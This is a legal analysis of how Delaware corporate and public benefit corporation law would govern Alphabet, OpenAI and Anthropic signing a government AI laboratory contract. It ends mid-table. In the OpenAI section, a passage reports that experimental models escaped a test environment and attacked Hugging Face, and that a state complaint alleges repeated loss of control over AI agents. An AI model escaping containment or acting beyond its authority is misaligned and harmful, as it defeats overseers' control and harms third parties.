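Larry Page held 27.4% of Alphabet's votes and Sergey Brin 25.3% on April 6, 2026, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The number of voting shares Alphabet reported in July was almost the same, so the founders very probably still had their combined majority, which was 52.7% in April.

Page and Brin hold these votes through only about 6% of all the company's shares. If the fee-paying contract cost stockholders $14 billion, they would bear roughly $860 million of it on those shares, and more on any non-voting stock they own. Other investors would bear most of the loss, even if the founders supported the contract out of public spirit. The founders' own losses would make it harder for a plaintiff to argue that they had a selfish interest in the deal. It also helps the board that seven of its ten directors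 are independent by the company's own count.

The researchers would presumably come from Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain team in 2023. DeepMind has no outside stockholders who could object. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had turned down DeepMind's request for a more independent legal structure, so Alphabet's board would make the decision.

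Alphabet's board would struggle to calculate the profit lost by lending those researchers, and so would a plaintiff trying to prove that the directors had ignored it. Alphabet's *Item 1. Business* describes some of the group's AI research as centralised in support of its various businesses. If progress on Gemini slowed, the damage would appear in Search, Google Cloud and YouTube, where it would be hard to separate from everything else that affects them. Many of DeepMind's staff are in London, and those who are not American citizens would generally be unable to get the clearances that classified work requires. Alphabet might therefore have to draw more heavily on its American teams, including people it could least spare.

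### Gains that fall outside the company

Alphabet's directors might argue that a government contract could benefit shareholders through their other investments. Most large investors own shares in hundreds of companies. If a government laboratory prevented cyberattacks across the economy, an index fund might gain more on its other holdings than it lost on Alphabet.

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, claimed that the company's directors had pursued its profits in ways that harmed the wider economy and so reduced the value of diversified investors' other shares. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim. He held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company and need not manage it to benefit their wider portfolios.

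McRitchie wanted to require directors to consider the wider economy, whereas Alphabet's board would want permission to do so. By the same reasoning, though, the board could not justify a $14 billion loss by pointing to gains at banks and hospitals that its stockholders also owned. It could count the part of the benefit that came back to Alphabet, for example if better defences made Google Cloud cheaper to protect and easier to sell.

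### What stockholders have said about government work

Some of Alphabet's investors already want more scrutiny of its government business. At the annual meeting on June 5, 2026, shareholders voted on Proposal 11, which asked the board to report on the risks of gaps in its oversight of customer and user data, including the risk that governments might use Google's services for surveillance or targeting. More than 40 investors supported the campaign, as did Norway's sovereign wealth fund (Nolan, 2026, *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). Google had recently made a deal with the Pentagon, and in 2025 it had dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons and some kinds of surveillance.

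The proposal received 6.01% of the vote. Without the Class B shares, support would have been an estimated 18.5%, according to the analysis of the annual meeting, assuming that all of those shares voted with the board. An earlier proposal, which asked the company to reassess its support for military and militarised policing agencies, won 9.22%, according to PRI's *Report on Policies Regarding Military and Militarized Policing Agencies*. Even without the founders' votes, most of the voting power in 2026 did not support a report on the subject, a much milder request than an end to government work.

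The board can learn little from these votes about how investors would view an operating contract. Investors who accept selling cloud services to the Pentagon at a profit might object to lending it the company's best researchers at a loss. But the directors should take the campaign's concern about recruitment seriously. Joshua Brockwell of Azzad Asset Management, one of the investors behind the campaign, told Nolan that students and potential employees had pledged not to work for Alphabet because of its government contracts. Some DeepMind staff in London began trying to form a union after the Pentagon deal. A board that counted recruitment among the laboratory's benefits would need to address these objections.

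### The three contracts at Alphabet

Alphabet's directors could very probably sign the fee-paying contract lawfully. Its annual cost of $2.8 billion is about 2% of the company's profit, and it could bring government business and expertise, though nobody can price these gains exactly. The board's Risk and Compliance Committee, set up in October 2025, could examine the liabilities. If the directors informed themselves properly and believed the company would benefit over time, a Delaware court would be unlikely to second-guess them.

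The no-fee contract is probably lawful too. It costs stockholders only $200 million a year more than the first deal, so a court that accepted the first would have little reason to reject the second on price alone. The missing fee would matter more as evidence of the directors' motive. A plaintiff would ask why a company worth more than $4 trillion had not asked to be paid, and the directors would need a better answer than patriotism, such as a full indemnity or useful commercial rights. If they conceded that they expected stockholders to be worse off even in the long run, signing would probably breach their duty of loyalty, even though the contract was neither a gift nor waste.

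The company-wide commitment is probably unlawful for Alphabet as it now stands. Alphabet had revenue of $402.8 billion in 2025, and under the commitment the government could interfere with any part of the business that produced it. It is hard to see how directors could honestly believe this would benefit stockholders unless the government paid an enormous sum or credibly threatened something worse. A general promise to put public direction above returns would also closely resemble the policy that the court refused to accept from craigslist's owners. The board would face a separate objection that it had given away its authority to manage the company.

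Page and Brin could change Alphabet's legal position by turning it into a public benefit corporation. Since 2020, Delaware has generally required only board approval and a majority of the outstanding votes for this, and the two founders together hold that majority.

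## How the public benefit corporation changes the test

If Page and Brin converted Alphabet into a PBC, its directors could accept a loss to stockholders for a named public benefit, and could say so openly. The directors of OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic can already do this, within the limits set by the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. The rest of Delaware's corporation statute applies to a PBC unless the subchapter provides otherwise, so a PBC's directors still owe duties of care and loyalty, and its board still has to manage the business.

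### What the statute requires

Section 362 requires a PBC to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it materially affects, and its named public benefit. That benefit can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on a category of people, entities, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. An AI company could probably name the defence of the United States as its public benefit, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has done so.

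Section 365(a) leaves the balancing to the board and assigns no weights. It also does not specify who counts as materially affected. For an AI company, that group could include employees, customers and people in other countries whom its models put at risk.

Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the named benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Someone harmed by a government laboratory's software could not sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting humanity's interests. Only stockholders with enough shares can enforce the balancing duty.

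The same subsection protects the directors from those stockholders through what lawyers call a safe harbour. It deems directors to have satisfied their fiduciary duties in a balancing decision if the decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The safe harbour resembles the business judgment rule, but a PBC's directors do not have to believe that stockholders will gain in the end. It also goes further than exculpation, because directors within it have breached no duty, so a court has no breach to stop by injunction.

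Section 365(c) can protect directors who fail to balance and fall outside the safe harbour. Unless they have a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, that failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation and indemnification, which is the company's reimbursement of directors' legal costs and losses. Directors with a standard exculpation clause would therefore rarely pay damages for failing to balance, although a court could still order the company to change course. This protection may have a gap, because exculpation clauses do not cover knowing violations of law, which section 365(c) does not mention. A plaintiff could argue that directors remain liable if their lawyers told them to balance and they refused.

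This protection became automatic only in 2020, under the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341*. Before then, a company had to write it into its charter, as Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* explains. The act also clarified that owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, which helps AI companies because many of their directors hold shares. It lowered the stockholder vote needed to become a PBC, or to stop being one, from two-thirds to a majority, though a company's own charter can require a larger vote.

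Section 366 requires the company to report to stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, then assesses the company against them. Many other states require an outside evaluation and a public annual report, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020), but Delaware leaves both optional. A company running a government laboratory could disclose even less if its most important work were classified.

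### The first ruling on PBC directors

Delaware's courts went thirteen years without ruling on what duties PBC directors owe. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook issued the first decision on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026).

The company, MPower Financing, lends to international students who want to study in the United States. Its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and it was running short. Two investment funds that already owned about a quarter of its stock offered $20 million. In exchange, they wanted the right to convert nearly $109 million of MPower's debt into shares at a price eventually set at $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. The conversion would raise the funds' stake to nearly 85% and cut the other stockholders' combined stake from 74.5%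 to about 15%.

A committee of three independent directors hired its own lawyers and bankers, looked for other offers and approved the deal. Holders of more than half the stock had written to object and ask for a vote, but the company never held one. Some of them sued, arguing that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal.

Cook dismissed the case. He held that PBC directors who sell control have no *Revlon* duty to seek the best price, because a rule that made price their only aim would contradict section 365(a). He did not decide whether courts should still examine such sales more strictly than other decisions. That question matters little for an operating contract, because a company that hires out a laboratory does not sell control of itself.

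Cook's reading of the safe harbour matters more. Stockholders must allege facts showing that the directors fell outside it. He reasoned that being "informed" relates to all three interests that PBC directors must balance, and the plaintiffs had complained only about the search for a better price. Taken literally, this could protect directors who studied the public benefit carefully and ignored the cost to stockholders. A later court would probably not go that far, because directors cannot sensibly weigh a cost they have not examined. Cook treated the last condition, about sound judgment, as the test for waste. The deal passed easily because MPower had received money it badly needed.

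The plaintiffs also argued that the committee had done no balancing at all. Cook rejected this argument because they had not alleged it in their complaint and had not asked to inspect the company's records before suing. He therefore did not decide whether directors who never tried to balance can still use the safe harbour. Section 365(b) favours such directors, because it does not list an attempt to balance among its conditions. But it is hard to see how directors could inform themselves about three competing interests without comparing them, and a judge might well treat the comparison as part of being informed.

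Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, the firm that advised Anthropic on its listing, read the decision as giving boards "significant protection and flexibility" when they act with a rational purpose (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). That reading is fair for careful, independent boards, but the case was an easy one because the plaintiffs conceded that the directors were independent and had not been grossly negligent, and because MPower needed the money. No Delaware court has yet judged a PBC board that knowingly gave up billions in profit for its public benefit, and the state's Supreme Court has not interpreted the balancing duty.

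### Balancing and ranking

A board that balances competing interests may still decide heavily in the public's favour. Suppose Anthropic's directors could delay a new model by three months to finish testing it for dangerous abilities, but the delay would cost $1 billion in profit. They might study the risk, the cost and the effect on customers, and choose the delay. The following year they might refuse to give up the same amount to reduce a much smaller risk. In both cases they would have balanced the interests before deciding.

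A promise to always put safety first would remove that comparison. The directors would have to accept the delay even if it cost $50 billion and reduced the risk only trivially. Such a rule ranks the interests, so their order decides every case regardless of the amounts at stake. A board that adopted it would have trouble showing that it managed the company "in a manner that balances" those interests, as section 365(a) requires.

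The best defence of a standing promise is that the directors can do their balancing when they make it, as they do when they sign any long contract. If a company leases a data centre for ten years, nobody thinks its directors neglect their job by not reconsidering the rent every month. Directors might also reasonably believe that a firm promise is worth more to the public than a series of separate decisions, because governments and customers can rely on it.

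This defence works best when the directors can roughly estimate what they are giving up, as they can with a five-year laboratory contract that costs about $14 billion. Nobody could estimate the cost of a promise covering every future decision. The defence is also stronger when the board can change its mind. Directors can repeal an internal policy of putting safety first when the facts change, but a contract binds the company even after they conclude that the balance has shifted.

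A company could instead put the ranking in its charter. Delaware lets a charter limit directors' powers if the limits are not contrary to state law, and investors who buy shares afterwards can read the terms first. But it is uncertain whether a PBC's charter may require directors to disregard stockholders altogether. Section 365(c) expressly allows the charter to change its rule on bad faith, but section 365(a) contains no similar exception. This suggests that the legislature meant every PBC to balance, whatever its charter provides. A clause covering only some kinds of decision would be easier to defend because stockholders' interests would still count in other decisions. OpenAI's charter has such a clause for safety and security.

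PBC status alone does not rank public benefit above profit at either company. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic describes the status as giving its board "legal latitude" to weigh the different interests. After the MPower ruling, the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) went further, writing that PBC directors "can and must balance" those interests. Under either description, directors must still consider returns before deciding to give them up.

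### When the government's priorities conflict with the public benefit

Under an operating contract, the laboratory would put government direction ahead of returns. Government direction is not one of the interests in section 362, so directors can give it weight only to the extent that following the government's priorities would help stockholders, the people the company affects, or the company's named public benefit.

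A contract to build safer AI would be easy to justify. If the laboratory developed ways to detect dangerous behaviour in advanced models and published most of its results, Anthropic's directors could say that the contract served the responsible development of AI, and OpenAI's directors could say that it helped make artificial general intelligence benefit humanity. Many people outside the company would also gain. The directors would still have to weigh the lost profit, but the other two interests they must balance would clearly support the contract.

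Suppose the government wanted the same researchers to build tools for breaking into other countries' power grids. Some directors might think such tools would deter attacks and keep the peace. Others would see a danger to millions of people abroad, who are also part of humanity. If the directors thought the tools would harm the named benefit, they would have to weigh that harm against the contract, even if it paid well. Alphabet's directors would have no comparable duty, although they might worry about the company's reputation.

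A board could reasonably give considerable weight to an elected government's view of what benefits the public, especially on threats about which officials have secret information. Some would go further and argue that the government is better placed than directors to decide. But American voters elect a government to serve the United States, while both companies have named benefits that extend to all of humanity. Officials may also choose projects for political reasons. A board that accepted every government priority as good for humanity would not be making an informed decision about the benefit.

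Purposes can also change during the contract. A laboratory that begins with defensive research could receive different orders after an election or at the start of a war, and the company might not be free to withdraw. The directors should therefore consider both the laboratory's first projects and what later officials might do with it. The contract would be much easier to defend under section 365(a) if it listed the permitted uses and let the company withdraw when the government went beyond them. The government might resist such terms because they would limit the control it was paying for.

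Secrecy could be a more serious legal problem for a PBC than for Alphabet. An ordinary board could approve a classified project mainly on its cost, legal risks and what the company would gain. To judge whether the project serves the named benefit, a PBC's directors also need to know what the work is for. If only two directors had security clearances, the others would have to rely on them to know its purpose.

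### Whether the balancing duty matters

Law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon argued in *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021) that the form changes less than its supporters hope. Stockholders keep most of the control, and the stated public benefits of large PBCs are usually too vague to restrain the companies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's stated benefits are open to the same criticism. It would almost always be difficult to prove that an AI project was bad for humanity in the long run, and the people it harmed could not sue to enforce the stated benefit anyway.

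Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, are sceptical for a different reason. Their 2026 paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, concerns companies that let guardians of a mission override investors. According to Fortune (2026), Fried argues that OpenAI's conversion into a PBC did not solve the underlying problem. The balancing duty does not settle who should win when those guardians and investors disagree, and an operating contract could easily start such a dispute.

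Others value the form for the freedom it gives directors. Leo Strine took a strict view of ordinary corporations, but in a 2014 article that Cook quoted, he wrote that the business judgment rule would protect a PBC board's good-faith balancing. He added that a PBC could choose a buyer who would treat workers and communities well, even if another bidder offered more. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He argues that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, the price was so high that they would have felt legally bound to sell. In a PBC, they could have weighed that concern against the money.

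These views are compatible, because the critics mostly describe how little the duty requires of directors, and whether directors may accept an operating contract depends more on what the duty allows. The same discretion would also protect a board that refused the contract to keep its researchers on commercial work, provided it had weighed the public benefit.

There is little experience with discretion on this scale. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly traded or soon will be. The better-known ones, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". Giving up $3 billion a year to run a government laboratory would be such a test.

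### The three contracts under section 365(b)

The PBC form helps directors most when they expect a lasting loss to stockholders and can show that the laboratory would serve the named benefit. The table compares Alphabet with a PBC that has no special charter terms, assuming that each has an informed and disinterested board.

| Contract | Alphabet | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Fee-paying contract, with an expected long-run gain to stockholders | Very probably lawful | Very probably lawful |
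| Fee-paying or no-fee contract, with a lasting loss but a clear gain for the named benefit | Probably a breach of loyalty | Probably lawful |
| Fee-paying or no-fee contract, with a lasting loss and uses that conflict with the named benefit | Probably a breach of loyalty | Doubtful |
| Company-wide commitment | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |

For the fee-paying contract, a PBC's directors would need to study the $14 billion loss, the effect on customers and other people, and the government's planned uses for the laboratory. The exchange would be far from waste, since the company would recover its costs, earn a fee and gain useful experience.

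The board could also be more candid than Alphabet's. The law firm Akerman advises PBC boards to record how they considered each of the three interests. The directors could admit in the minutes that stockholders would probably lose money and explain why the board thought the safety research was worth the loss. If they justified the loss as "in the national interest", which is not one of the interests in the statute, they would also need to explain how serving the nation would benefit humanity or the people the company affects.

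The no-fee contract adds only $1 billion to the loss over five years, so it should pass as well. Cook quoted earlier cases under which a company commits waste only if it gets "nothing whatsoever for what it gave". MPower plainly received something, and Cook did not have to decide whether progress towards a PBC's named benefit would be enough on its own. It probably should be, because a person of sound judgment could approve spending money on part of the company's purpose. A PBC might therefore also be able to pay for some of the laboratory's data centres, though it would be much riskier for Alphabet to do the same. The amount would still matter, since no sensible director would ruin the company for a small public gain.

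If the laboratory's uses conflicted with the named benefit, the directors would have to explain why they had accepted a loss to stockholders for work that also harmed the mission. They might point to the people the work would protect, and a court would give them considerable latitude. Without such a reason, a judge might doubt that anyone of sound judgment would approve the contract. A profitable contract with the same uses would be easier to defend, because stockholders would gain from it.

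The company-wide commitment is harder to defend because the board would stop making the decisions that section 365(b) protects. Officials would apply the government's priorities each time they cancelled a product or moved a research team, and nobody would have to balance the three interests. Even at signing, the directors could not know how much stockholders might lose or what work they were committing the company to support. If the directors argued that they had balanced the interests once and concluded that public direction of the whole company was best for humanity, they would be extending a protection for particular decisions to years of decisions by someone else.

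If a court rejected that argument, section 365(c) would probably still protect the directors from paying damages, provided they had no conflict of interest and the charter contained the usual exculpation clause. But the court could order the company not to carry out the commitment. The safe harbour covers only fiduciary duties, so it would not validate a contract that the charter prohibited or that gave away powers Delaware law reserves to the board.

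## OpenAI: a charter that excludes profit from safety and security decisions

OpenAI's directors have the same balancing duty as those of any other public benefit corporation, except on safety and security issues. On those, the company's charter requires them to consider only the Mission. An operating contract to build cyberdefences or test dangerous models would raise such issues from the start. The board might therefore have to judge some, or perhaps all, of the contract without considering what stockholders would lose.

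### The October 2025 agreements

The rule came out of OpenAI's negotiation with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control and leave the nonprofit as a minority stockholder that funded work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose a restructuring only after OpenAI had dropped that plan and accepted about twenty conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's conditions, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises Delaware's, which are nearly the same.

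Under both agreements, the OpenAI Foundation keeps its power over the company's board as long as it holds its Class N shares, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give them up. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, the Mission and the public. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are all of humanity, and could sue the Foundation's directors if they neglected the Mission to please investors.

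Other stockholders can remove the company's directors only by a two-thirds vote, and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and a former employee who had campaigned against the original plan. If the Foundation voted its 26% stake against a removal, the removal would need the votes of nine-tenths of all the other shares. Later funding has probably diluted that stake a little, but investors who objected to an operating contract would still need Microsoft's help, and the Foundation would choose the replacement directors.

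### What the directors may consider

The mission-only clause applies to "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". On these issues, the directors may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Suppose a model would earn $5 billion but might help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Anthropic's directors could weigh the $5 billion against the danger when deciding whether to release it, but OpenAI's may consider only whether the release would help artificial general intelligence benefit humanity.

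Money could still affect the decision indirectly. The directors might argue that a bankrupt company cannot pursue the Mission, or that a loss would shrink the Foundation's charitable budget. Through its 26% stake, the Foundation would bear about $3.6 billion of the $14 billion that the fee-paying contract costs over five years. The bankruptcy argument has some force because OpenAI burns so much cash. But if directors could use either argument to avoid any large loss, the clause would hardly restrain them.

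The charter excludes "any other interest" as well as profit, so directors making safety and security decisions cannot treat the national interest or the government's wishes as reasons in themselves. They could follow an official's advice on protecting a model if they agreed that it would benefit humanity, but not merely because the contract gave the official the final decision. A contract that put these decisions under government control would therefore probably breach the charter, however much the government paid.

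The clause does not require the directors to choose the safest option. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI removed the last references to safety from the mission statement in its nonprofit tax filings. The legal purpose in the nonprofit's 2020 certificate mentions safe development only as something the nonprofit may support. Directors could honestly disagree about whether helping the US government build powerful AI quickly would benefit humanity or be reckless.

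The memorandum describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a), and both attorneys general accepted it, but no Delaware court is known to have ruled on it.

### Whether the contract is a safety and security issue

OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in a review of the company's first year under the agreements. The phrase could cover a whole laboratory contract or only some of its terms.

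It is easy to argue that the clause covers the whole contract if the laboratory exists to improve security and works with OpenAI's most capable models. The clause also covers every decision that members of the Safety and Security Committee make in that role. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, host Rob Wiblin observed that if the committee could define the phrase itself, there would be "almost no limit" to the constraints it could put on releases. The committee might then bring an operating contract under the clause by reviewing it. But its authority concerns how OpenAI develops and deploys models, so it probably could not make an office lease a safety issue by voting on it.

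Applying the clause to the whole contract would have odd results. The directors could not consider the $14 billion loss, or bargain for a higher fee for the stockholders' sake. They would have no permitted reason to refuse even the no-fee contract if they thought the laboratory would serve the Mission better than the company's commercial work, and they would have to refuse the contract, whatever the fee, if they thought the laboratory would harm the Mission.

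Alternatively, signing the contract is an ordinary commercial decision with some safety and security parts. The board would balance the usual three interests when it considered the fee, the length of the contract and who owned the results. It would consider only the Mission when it decided who could use the models, how to protect them from theft, what tests they must pass and when OpenAI could stop the work.

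This second interpretation is more convincing. The clause refers to "issues", and one contract can raise many. The words "related to the OpenAI enterprise" point towards the safety of OpenAI's own technology, not national security in general. Almost everything a frontier AI company does has some effect on safety, so a broad interpretation would leave few decisions to the balancing duty. Even Not For Private Gain, which argued that the Mission should come first in every decision, criticised the clause for not explicitly covering other matters such as lobbying.

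Some terms would still be hard to classify. Lending the government 200 researchers looks like a commercial decision unless they include the people who watch OpenAI's own models for dangerous behaviour, which would make it a safety issue. The board could reduce the risk of a mistake by settling the safety terms first, without seeing any financial forecasts. It would have to reject the deal if it could not get terms that served the Mission, and otherwise would then weigh the cost to stockholders separately.

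A board that did this could probably accept a contract for research on safer AI, with or without a fee, whichever interpretation a court preferred. If an investor complained that the directors had ignored profit when deciding a safety term, the directors could answer that the charter required them to. They would find it much harder to justify running a laboratory that built offensive cyberweapons, because they could not weigh the fee or the country's military needs against harm to the Mission.

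### Who would have to approve the contract or hear about it

An operating contract would not automatically need the Foundation's consent, but some versions of it would.

| Who | When the agreements require it | Would an operating contract qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation: written approval in advance | Sale of material assets or of the company; a change to the charter's public benefit article or to the governance guidelines; more Class N shares; new shares that vote on directors; charter or bylaw changes that single out Class N for harm | Only if OpenAI also sold the government something like a leading model, or gave it votes |
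| Safety and Security Committee: approval | Company actions relating to safety and security | Almost certainly, for at least some terms |
| California Attorney General: 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents | A change of control; a change to the Mission in the charter; a material cut in Class N rights; moving either headquarters out of California | Not for an ordinary laboratory contract |
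| California Attorney General: advance notice, with no fixed period | A material change in the committee's authority | Yes, if officials could overrule the committee |

Supplying staff to a laboratory is not a sale of assets, and letting the government own what they invent there probably is not one either, but handing over an existing model might be. The memorandum measures the sale against the company and its subsidiaries as a whole, and leaves the details to other documents. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, so a $10 billion data centre would be only about 1.2% of the company. OpenAI's best model would be far more important to the company than the model's cost suggests.

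The 21-day notice gives California time to object, but the attorney general would have to persuade a court to stop the transaction. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. A notice does not count until it contains all the material facts, which could be a problem if the contract were classified, since state officials might not be allowed to read the parts they needed. A sale of material assets is not on the 21-day list, so the Foundation could approve one without giving this notice unless control of the company also changed.

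The committee's approval right is the most serious obstacle to public direction. The committee can require safeguards and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. Its oversight extends to affiliates that OpenAI controls, so putting the laboratory in a subsidiary would not avoid it. If officials ordered the laboratory to install a new cyberdefence model across federal agencies within a week, and the committee wanted two more months of testing, OpenAI could not obey both. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI had classed its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities by September 2026, and a cyberdefence laboratory would probably want models like it.

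The contract would therefore need a term allowing OpenAI to delay or stop work when the committee required it. Officials might accept this for research but not for a system they relied on in a crisis. Even with the term, if the government owned the model and had its own copy, the committee could withdraw OpenAI's staff but could not stop officials from using the model.

The company-wide commitment would conflict with the committee's power over every model OpenAI makes. To remove the conflict, OpenAI would have to change the committee's authority and the mission-only clause. The Foundation's directors could agree to those changes only if they believed that giving up control served the Mission, and both attorneys general could challenge that judgment. Without the changes, the commitment would almost certainly breach OpenAI's charter, even if general PBC law allowed it.

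### The promise to stop competing

The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles first published in 2018, commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. It leaves the details to an agreement in each case, but suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This seems at first to commit OpenAI to helping a government laboratory that met these conditions, even at the expense of its own business.

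A laboratory that OpenAI ran for the government would probably not qualify at the start, because it would depend on OpenAI's researchers and perhaps its models, and so could hardly be ahead of OpenAI. Better candidates would be a national project that pooled the staff and computing power of several companies, or a government laboratory run by a rival that had taken the lead. No other project can meet the condition if OpenAI builds artificial general intelligence first, which may happen soon. Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call artificial general intelligence by the end of the year, according to Not For Private Gain.

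The hardest question would be whether a government project was "value-aligned". The OpenAI Charter does not define the term, but it commits OpenAI to spreading the benefits of AI widely and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. A laboratory that shared its safety research with other countries and accepted outside inspection might meet that standard, but one that worked in secret to give a single state a lasting military advantage probably would not. A government laboratory would also have to be careful about safety, and one racing a foreign rival might not be. It would have to meet this requirement even if, as some people would argue, a democratic government is a safer owner of such technology than any company.

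The promise probably does not bind the company in the way its certificate of incorporation does. 80,000 Hours describes the promise as binding, but Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be in the certificate to bind the company legally, and it is not there. California's memorandum requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out the Mission. An attorney general could complain if OpenAI ignored those principles altogether, but a court probably could not order OpenAI to assist a particular laboratory, because the promise leaves every important term to a later agreement.

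The promise is more useful to directors who want to help such a project. OpenAI originally justified it by saying it feared that a race in the late stages of building artificial general intelligence would leave no time for safety precautions. There is a good argument that a decision to stop competing for that reason is entirely a safety issue, in which case the directors would have to disregard profit when making it. They would still have to preserve the committee's powers, so the promise could support a decision to slow OpenAI's commercial work but not an open-ended agreement to take the government's orders. As of September 2026, the promise was still on OpenAI's website, but the company had given little sign of how it would carry it out.

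### How the structure has worked so far

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the structure's first year. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only the Foundation.

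If the Foundation had to approve an operating contract, the nine shared directors would mostly be reviewing a deal they had already made for the company. They would have to balance stockholders' interests when acting for the company but serve only the Mission when acting for the Foundation. The agreements require annual training on these separate duties, which seems a modest remedy. Several directors also run businesses that buy from OpenAI or stand to gain from its growth. The committee offers a better chance of independent review because Kolter and Christiano sit on it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

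*Musk v. Altman* provides the best evidence that the committee uses its powers. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued to block the restructuring, and the judge indicated that she could block it if he had the right to sue, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026 and did not undo the restructuring. In September the Foundation still held its Class N shares, and the company had not amended its charter.

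Kolter testified at the trial that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice. Its requests for more information had held up other releases, and Kolter said that nobody had resisted. The committee can therefore delay a product, though the reasons for the delays and their length are not public. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a less reassuring account of the Foundation, describing it as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

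The committee's record outside product releases is less clear. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but has not said whether the committee had known about the earlier warning signs. California later sued the Foundation and the company under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly put growth ahead of safety, and that it admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state proves these allegations, it will be harder for OpenAI to argue that its directors leave profit out of safety and security decisions.

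OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, agreed in February 2026, is the closest precedent for an operating contract. Not For Private Gain asked whether the committee had reviewed the deal or influenced its terms, and OpenAI had not disclosed the answer by September. If the committee approved the deal, OpenAI presumably regards at least part of a defence contract as a safety and security issue. If the committee never saw it, either OpenAI interprets "safety and security" narrowly or its safeguards failed. The group also found no public sign that the committee had its own staff, without which its part-time members would struggle to supervise a $10 billion laboratory.

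OpenAI's first annual report on its progress towards the Mission could have answered some of these questions. It was due around the end of October 2026, and OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain reviewed the company's compliance in September. A stock market listing would probably reveal more, since investors would need to know which decisions exclude their financial interests. But OpenAI's June 2026 draft filing is confidential, and its investors still have no public account of how much of the business the clause covers.

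## Anthropic: directors chosen by a trust, votes held by founders

Anthropic's charter has no equivalent of OpenAI's mission-only clause, so its directors must weigh profit even when deciding safety questions. Unusually, a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors, and the co-founders' votes decide the remaining seats. The investors who would bear most of the cost of an operating contract cannot elect a director on their own.

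### The five classes of stock

Anthropic set out five classes of stock in its October 2026 registration statement. Only Classes A and N carry a claim on the company's profits.

| Class | Main holders | What it votes on | Say over an operating contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | General stockholder matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Only if the contract needs a stockholder vote |
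| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Almost none |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | Indirect, through the directors it chooses |
| F | Founder LLC | General stockholder matters, including the other directors' election, with 50.1% of the vote | Decisive if the contract needs a general stockholder vote |
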